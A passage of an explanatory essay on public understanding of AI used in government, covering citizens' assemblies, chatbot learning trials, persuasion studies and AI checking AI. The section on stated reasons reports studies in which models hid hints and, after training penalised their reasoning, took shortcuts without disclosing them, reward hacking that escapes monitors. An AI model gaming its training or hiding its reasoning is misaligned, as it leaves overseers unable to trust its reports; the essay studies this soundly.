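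This would answer Lafont's objection, since nobody would have to defer to a discussion they had missed. But it would be hard to get enough people to come. At Meta's forum, the German participants improved most, by about 11 points on a short quiz. If everyone who joined a national discussion learned that much, 36% of voters would have to attend to produce the average gain of 4 points that we estimated for Oregon's page. The comparison is rough because the quizzes were different, but 36% is far above the turnout for the Norwegian events, where fewer than one in 100 of the people drawn took part. A holiday and $150 would attract many more than that. If a million people came, the payments alone would cost $150 million.

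Other critics of random selection think it misses how people gain power in a democracy. On this view, which owes a lot to Dewey, citizens work out what they want by organising with others over years. These critics think politicians listen to such a group because it will still be there at the next election, whereas a mini-public breaks up when its report is finished.

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a lasting public that formed around the algorithm that decides which American patients are offered donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families gained a place in it. The participants argued for about ten years over how much weight to give factors such as age, and reached a compromise most of them could accept. People who were not programmers came to understand a good deal about the choices inside the system because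 they had strong reasons to learn and the time to do it.

The British postmasters' alliance, another example, campaigned for about a decade before the High Court ruled in its favour, while a citizens' jury on Horizon would have disbanded after a few weekends. But organised groups exist only where people know that they share a problem, and the innocent households that the invented agency investigates do not know that they share one. A mini-public that studied the agency's records could discover what these households have in common, and a tenants' union or a network of welfare advisers could then use its report for years.

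### An assembly for the world

Some campaigners want to use mini-publics for decisions about AI that no single country can make. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, set out an early form of the idea in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore and Tang returned to it in September 2026 in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. It appeared less than two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said development should slow down.

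Landemore and Tang compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. As an invented example, suppose a company gains 3 points by racing whatever its rival does, 4 if both slow down, and nothing if it slows down alone. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down gains it 4*p* points on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. So each side needs strong assurance that the other will slow down too. Landemore and Tang argue that inspectors can't provide enough assurance if they are brought in by the companies and judge them against limits the companies set themselves. They want a witness that all sides find credible, and think an assembly independent of companies and governments could help.

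The assembly's members could not look inside an AI system, so they would rely on the inspectors' reports. They could add their own judgment of those reports, which would be useful if the US and Chinese governments trusted the assembly more than they trusted each other. Nobody has shown that they would. The comparison also fails if either government would rather win the race than share a slowdown, because then no assurance would be enough.

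For the billions of people not selected, the assembly would mainly provide a cue that a group of ordinary people from many countries looked into AI development and thinks it should, or should not, be slower. That could be valuable to someone who trusts neither the companies nor her own government. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) goes further, saying that a global assembly "activates and educates millions of people". It might, but the world has roughly six billion adults. If 60 million of them read a statement and gained 10 points, the average gain across all adults would be 0.1 points. Many more would see only a headline, like the readers of the news story in Lapland.

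Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a process that includes more people. It would start with a global consultation in which AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI. Online discussions between people would follow, and then local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbots' users may be unrepresentative and that the models aren't neutral. The consultation would collect opinions quickly, but answering questions is a poor way to learn who runs a system or how often it fails. The referendums look more promising for public understanding because they would give people a reason to read what the assemblies had found. Governments that run referendums also have every voter's address already, so they could mail the findings to everyone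 voting.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants both global deliberation and many small community assemblies. It has sent the United Nations recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September 2026 the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies.

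Even 10,000 assemblies of 40 people would include only about one adult in 15,000, but they could examine systems close to home. An assembly in the town where the woman lost her housing payment could ask the agency who bought its system and how many payments the system stops there, then write the answers on one page. If the agency enclosed that page with every letter about a stopped payment, the page would reach the people with the most reason to read it.

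## Can AI explain an AI-run state to its citizens?

A chatbot can answer each person's questions, while a printed page gives every reader the same facts. A woman whose housing payment stopped can ask about her own claim, and a reporter can ask how many other people lost theirs. If the answers were reliable, AI could make government easier to understand even while taking over more of its work.

### A government people could question

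Caputo (2026), a law professor, makes a detailed case for this hope in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The paper starts from an old problem. Governments hire experts to handle complicated matters such as railway rates and air pollution, and then judges, legislators and citizens can't follow what the experts do. American courts have coped mainly by checking procedure. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's science is right can still see whether the agency kept a record, gave reasons and answered objections.

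Over time the procedure has become hard to follow. When the US Environmental Protection Agency changed a single limit on fine-particle pollution, the process took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency wrote a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could reduce the work of reading such material enough that outsiders could examine the decision itself.

His first example is how agencies make new rules. An agency would publish a plain explanation of each proposal, with a chatbot that answers questions and links to the documents behind its answers. The chatbot would also help people turn a complaint into a comment the agency must address, by identifying which part of the record they dispute and what evidence they have. Software would then group the comments by objection so that the agency could reply to each group. Ten thousand copies of one form letter would count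 as a sign of public feeling, but not as separate pieces of evidence.

Explanations of decisions about individuals could improve too. People who are refused disability benefits often get a form letter that cites regulations. An AI system could instead tell a claimant that her medical records didn't show she was unable to do desk work, list the jobs the agency thinks she could do, and describe the evidence she would need to win an appeal.

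Legislators' staff, meanwhile, could ask which assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on. Suppose a rule costs $900 million now and prevents harm worth $2 billion in 20 years' time. Economists usually count future benefits for less than present ones, by a fixed percentage a year. At 3% a year, the benefit is worth

$2 billion / 1.03²⁰ ≈ $1.1 billion

today, so the rule is worth having. At 7% it is worth only about $520 million, and the rule looks like a waste of money. A legislator who can't check the pollution model can still have an opinion on how much the health of people in 20 years' time should count, once somebody shows her that the answer depends on it.

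Caputo doesn't want AI to make that kind of choice. He warns that officials could use an AI system to pass off a political judgment as a neutral calculation, and he wants AI to lay out such trade-offs for people to settle. He also says his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing AI systems rose as fast as their complexity, because the new records he wants agencies to keep would then just add paperwork.

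### What could a chatbot tell a claimant?

People already take this sort of problem to AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations, including ones about state services, involved seeking information, writing or processing documents. So the woman who moved flat may well paste her letter into a chatbot, though how much it can tell her depends on what it can read.

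| What the chatbot can read | What it could tell her | What she would understand |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The agency scores claims with an AI system that the minister chose, and this is how to complain | Awareness and responsibility |
| Her file as well | Two databases have different dates for her move, and her lease would settle the matter | A likely reason, which she can dispute |
| The scoring system as well | Her score was 90, and it falls to 40 if the dates match | The mechanism in her own case |
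| Other people's claims as well | 400 of the 4,000 innocent households had the same mismatch | Outcomes |

A chatbot could manage the first row today if the agency has published the facts. But if it can't see her file and offers a reason anyway, such as her recent change of job, she may spend weeks disputing the wrong thing. The other rows need the agency's cooperation. The last row would be the most useful for oversight, but an agency could not let a chatbot disclose other people's files, so it would have to release only totals or limit access to an auditor.

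### Do people learn from chatbots?

About 13% of eligible voters in Britain used a chatbot to look up political information in the run-up to the 2024 election, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then tested what people learn this way. They asked 1,147 people to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

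Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search engine users about 20. The chatbots dated from 2024, so current ones may do better, but search engines have changed too and now often put an AI summary above the results.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports results from two national American samples. People who used ChatGPT to look into crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people who had no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

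A chatbot seems to have a clearer advantage when the answer is deep in a long document. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, tested one that drew its answers from California's official voter guide, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. They gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or the guide and paid them for correct answers about a ballot measure. Both groups did equally well on questions answered in the first page or two of the guide's entry. On questions that required reading further, chatbot users got 89% right and guide users 76%. Chatbot users were also less than half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer.

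About a week later, the voters took another quiz without either source, and both groups got about 66% right. The chatbot had helped people find answers in the guide, but its users remembered no more than people who had searched the guide themselves.

| Trial | Chatbot compared with | Difference while people had the chatbot | Difference a week later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 people | Web search | None | Not measured |
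| Ash and colleagues, 1,463 people | Official voter guide | 14 points on harder questions, none on easy ones | None |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 194 people | Web search | None detected | Not measured |
| Jaidka and colleagues, about 2,200 people | No correction | Small gain | None, and possibly a loss |

The third trial in the table, *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), tested more than knowledge of facts. People researched a question such as whether schools should require uniforms, then listed arguments on both sides and explained their own view. Chatbot users and search users did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they listed or how well they reasoned. With fewer than 100 people per tool, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that those who learned from AI summaries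 gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web.

The last trial is the most discouraging, because its chatbot tried to teach a skill. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. The chatbot took people through five steps, asking them to compare the picture with the caption, look at the source and weigh the evidence before it gave its verdict. Other participants got a written explanation, a set of links or no correction.

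The chatbot was the only method that clearly improved people's judgment of what was true, and the gain was small. Its average user did better than about 54% of people who got no correction. A week later the gain was gone, and chatbot users had slipped by 0.1 points on a five-point scale compared with the uncorrected group, though that drop could be due to chance. In India, they also seemed to get worse at judging captions the chatbot had never discussed.

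None of these trials covered an automated system that a government uses, so they are only indirect evidence of what a chatbot could teach people about a benefits agency. How much people learn may also depend more on them than on the chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that people's engagement in a political conversation with a chatbot, and their confidence that they can take part in politics, matter more than the chatbot's explanations.

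### Is it enough to be able to look things up?

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) points out that a correct answer or a clear explanation doesn't prove that someone has understood anything. A better test is to take the AI away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam where nobody had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

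People may lose some skill at judging news in the same way. MIT News reported in June 2026 on a study of 67 people who judged news items over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the last week their accuracy without it had fallen by about 15%. The study was small, and the loss would matter less if people could always use the chatbot.

For some purposes, citizens can look up what they need without remembering it later. A woman whose payment has been stopped needs to know this week which document to send and when it is due, and it doesn't matter if she forgets both by next year. A voter filling in a ballot at home can look up the official figures as she goes.

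Looking things up works badly when people don't know there is something to look up. If the woman doesn't know a computer was involved, she won't ask a chatbot about it. Someone who hears a minister boast on the radio that a system found 1,000 bad claims has to notice right then that he left out the innocent households. The Ugandan children who learned to ask about fair comparisons could do so whenever they heard a claim, and a chatbot on a phone can't replace that ability.

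A chatbot can also only help people who choose to use it. Ash and colleagues let participants keep using the chatbot or the guide after the first survey and sent them a reminder with a link, but only about 14% went back within the week. If 14% of an electorate used such a chatbot and gained 14 points on harder questions, the average voter would gain about 2 points, and only while the chatbot was open. More encouragingly, at the end of the first survey, 12% of the chatbot's users clicked to learn about another ballot measure, compared with 7% of the guide's users.

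Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, propose that AI in citizens' assemblies should exercise people's ability to reason instead of reasoning for them. It could turn a dense briefing into a podcast, for example, or sort members' questions for the experts, but it shouldn't weigh the competing arguments for the members. This rule is sensible and would suit other settings too. The Turkish hints support it, but the five-step chatbot also made people do some of the reasoning, and their gains disappeared within a week.

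### Errors and persuasion

An AI can mislead people without inventing anything. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that most of the ten models they tested tended to overstate how general the findings were. Three popular models did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts, and asking the models to be accurate did not fix the problem.

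Suppose an auditor writes that the 5,000 claims ranked highest by the benefits agency's system last year included ten times as many bad claims as random checks would have found. A summary might read "AI is ten times better at detecting fraud". This omits the year and the comparison with random checks, and it changes "bad claims", which include honest mistakes, to "fraud". A reader could easily take it to mean that the system is better than a trained official. The models in that study are now old, and today's models may be more careful, but the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones.

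A chatbot's errors are more worrying when its operator wants people to reach a particular conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Training models to persuade and instructing them to fill their answers with facts made them more persuasive but also made their claims less accurate.

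A benefits agency could unintentionally adopt a chatbot that discourages valid appeals. Suppose it tries two versions, and 10% of flagged claimants appeal after using the first but only 6% after using the second. The agency keeps the second because it seems to explain decisions better, but it may instead be talking people with good cases out of appealing. An agency willing to check could review a sample of the claims that nobody appealed.

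Other evidence suggests that AI persuasion has limits. When Luettgau and colleagues instructed a chatbot to push one side of an issue, its users' beliefs changed no differently from those of people who used the ordinary version. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with registered American voters, two months of hidden persuasion barely changed their views. These results are only mildly reassuring about a claimant who asks whether an appeal is worth the trouble, because she may lack the other sources and firm opinions of people who have argued about immigration for years.

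Warnings about AI can help people resist persuasion, but they can also make people wary of good information. In experiments described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a short general warning gave people some protection against a chatbot that then tried to change their minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct 2,144 Americans who each held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject. It changed fewer minds when people had first read that it might be politically biased. A warning that makes people doubt everything a chatbot tells them will protect them from propaganda, but it will also make them doubt accurate figures from an auditor.

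### Can we believe a system's stated reasons?

When the woman asks why the agency flagged her claim, the decision may have come from an ordinary scoring model, which produces a number but no reasons. A separate language model would then have to write the letter to her, and it might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score. Caputo calls this a hallucinated rationale and suggests that agencies check each stated reason against the file and against how the system treats similar cases.

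If a language model handles the claim itself, it may write out its reasoning step by step before it reaches a decision. What it writes can differ from what determines its answer, even though the reasoning looks like a much better record because it comes first and seems to lead to the result. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer of one of the company's models, the hint appeared in the model's written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

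Training can widen this gap. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had already seen something similar when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it meant to.

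This probably happened because training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the penalty, so the model need not have intended to deceive anyone. A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can take fewer shortcuts or stop writing about them, and both get the same reward. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose the benefits agency uses an AI agent to check documents, and its log sometimes reads "lease not opened, address assumed correct". Alarmed officials have the supplier train the agent until such lines become rare. An auditor who reads only the logs will think the agent has improved greatly. To find out whether it now opens the leases, she has to test it, for example by putting a wrong address in 100 leases and counting how many it catches.

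Stated reasons are still useful because auditors can use them to decide where to look, and a claimant can dispute a reason that is factually wrong even if it didn't drive the decision. But an agency that offers a system's written reasoning as proof of how it decided is claiming more than anyone can currently show. Pressure to make that reasoning look respectable may also make it less informative.

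### What people want from AI

A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked people how they would most like their community to make decisions. Almost half (49.7%) chose to decide for themselves with an AI that helps them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, while 8.4% wanted another person to. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6% thought AI should never set a criminal sentence.

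More than three quarters of respondents thought an AI-written report on what a decision would mean for their own household would make them more likely to get involved. But nearly half said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing, a problem a clearer report would not fix.

The survey had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and about 1,040 of them answered the question on what stops people from having a say. The participants came from an online recruitment service and two thirds were under 35, so they were probably more at ease with AI than most people. The organisers warn against treating the results as a representative poll.

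Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed a representative sample of 1,850 Germans descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising material, checking facts or dealing with disruptive participants. In the descriptions each participant read, AI did three of the tasks and a human did the other three. People were less interested in joining a discussion when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality.

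The two results are less contradictory than they look. Someone may welcome a chatbot explaining a proposal to her in private and still dislike software managing her conversation with her neighbours. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the German tasks included summarising and fact-checking. Germans may also be more sceptical of AI than the young internet users in the other survey. In both surveys, people reacted to a description of the AI without trying it.

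In the German experiment, the drop in interest was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial. If the organisers of a mini-public announce that AI will moderate a discussion about the benefits agency's scoring system, the people most worried about AI may stay at home, leaving a group that starts out friendlier to the system than the public is. Software moderated both the Norwegian Deliberative Poll and Meta's forum on chatbots.

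### Who checks the explainer?

If citizens need AI to understand what the state's AI does, they also need some way to tell whether the explanation is right. Using AI for this too has an advantage, because an AI auditor could read every decision an agency makes, while an auditor who checks a sample will probably miss a rare fault.

An AI that checks another AI's explanations might not recognise the faulty ones. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faulty explanations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same one only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second checker misses the same explanations as the first, 10% will still get past both. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar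 mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

One proposal is to have rival AI explainers argue with each other. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this. People answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI systems that could read it argued for opposite answers, using quotations that software checked against the text. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help, and they didn't have to trust either system. But every question had one right answer and the evidence was in the text, whereas two AI systems arguing about the benefits agency could not quote a figure the agency had never collected.

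Links to original records have had mixed results. In the experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it gave its sources. In the trial with false captions, links alone had no clear effect on how well people judged what was true, though they made people less willing to share the false claims. Links are probably most useful to the few readers who follow them, such as reporters or welfare advisers, who can then warn everyone else.

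Developers and researchers could also publish test results, so that people know which explainers to rely on. *DeliberationBench* is a public test of how AI models influence their users' views on subjects like taxes and voting rules. Experts can use tests like this to see which models to worry about. Researchers have yet to test whether they help ordinary citizens choose a chatbot, and a good score on tax policy would not show that a model explains benefit decisions accurately.

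The remaining proposal is for someone other than the agency to provide the explainer. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that used non-partisan data from the website Ballotpedia. In an experiment with 2,474 Californians and Texans, people who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, and their choice of candidate matched their policy preferences better than that of people who used their usual sources. The team is now working on a similar assistant with the non-profit VoteMate. This is good evidence that independent groups can build something people will trust. It doesn't show that an independent explainer is more accurate than a government's own, because nobody in the experiment used a government one.

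Using AI to check AI is circular only if the check uses no outside evidence. The claimant can provide her lease, and an auditor can visit 100 flagged households and count how many did nothing wrong. An independent explainer could use both. Elections are an easy case for it because the ballot and the candidates' positions are public. To explain a stopped payment, however, it would need the claimant's file and the auditor's count, and the agency decides whether to release the file and whether anyone does the count.
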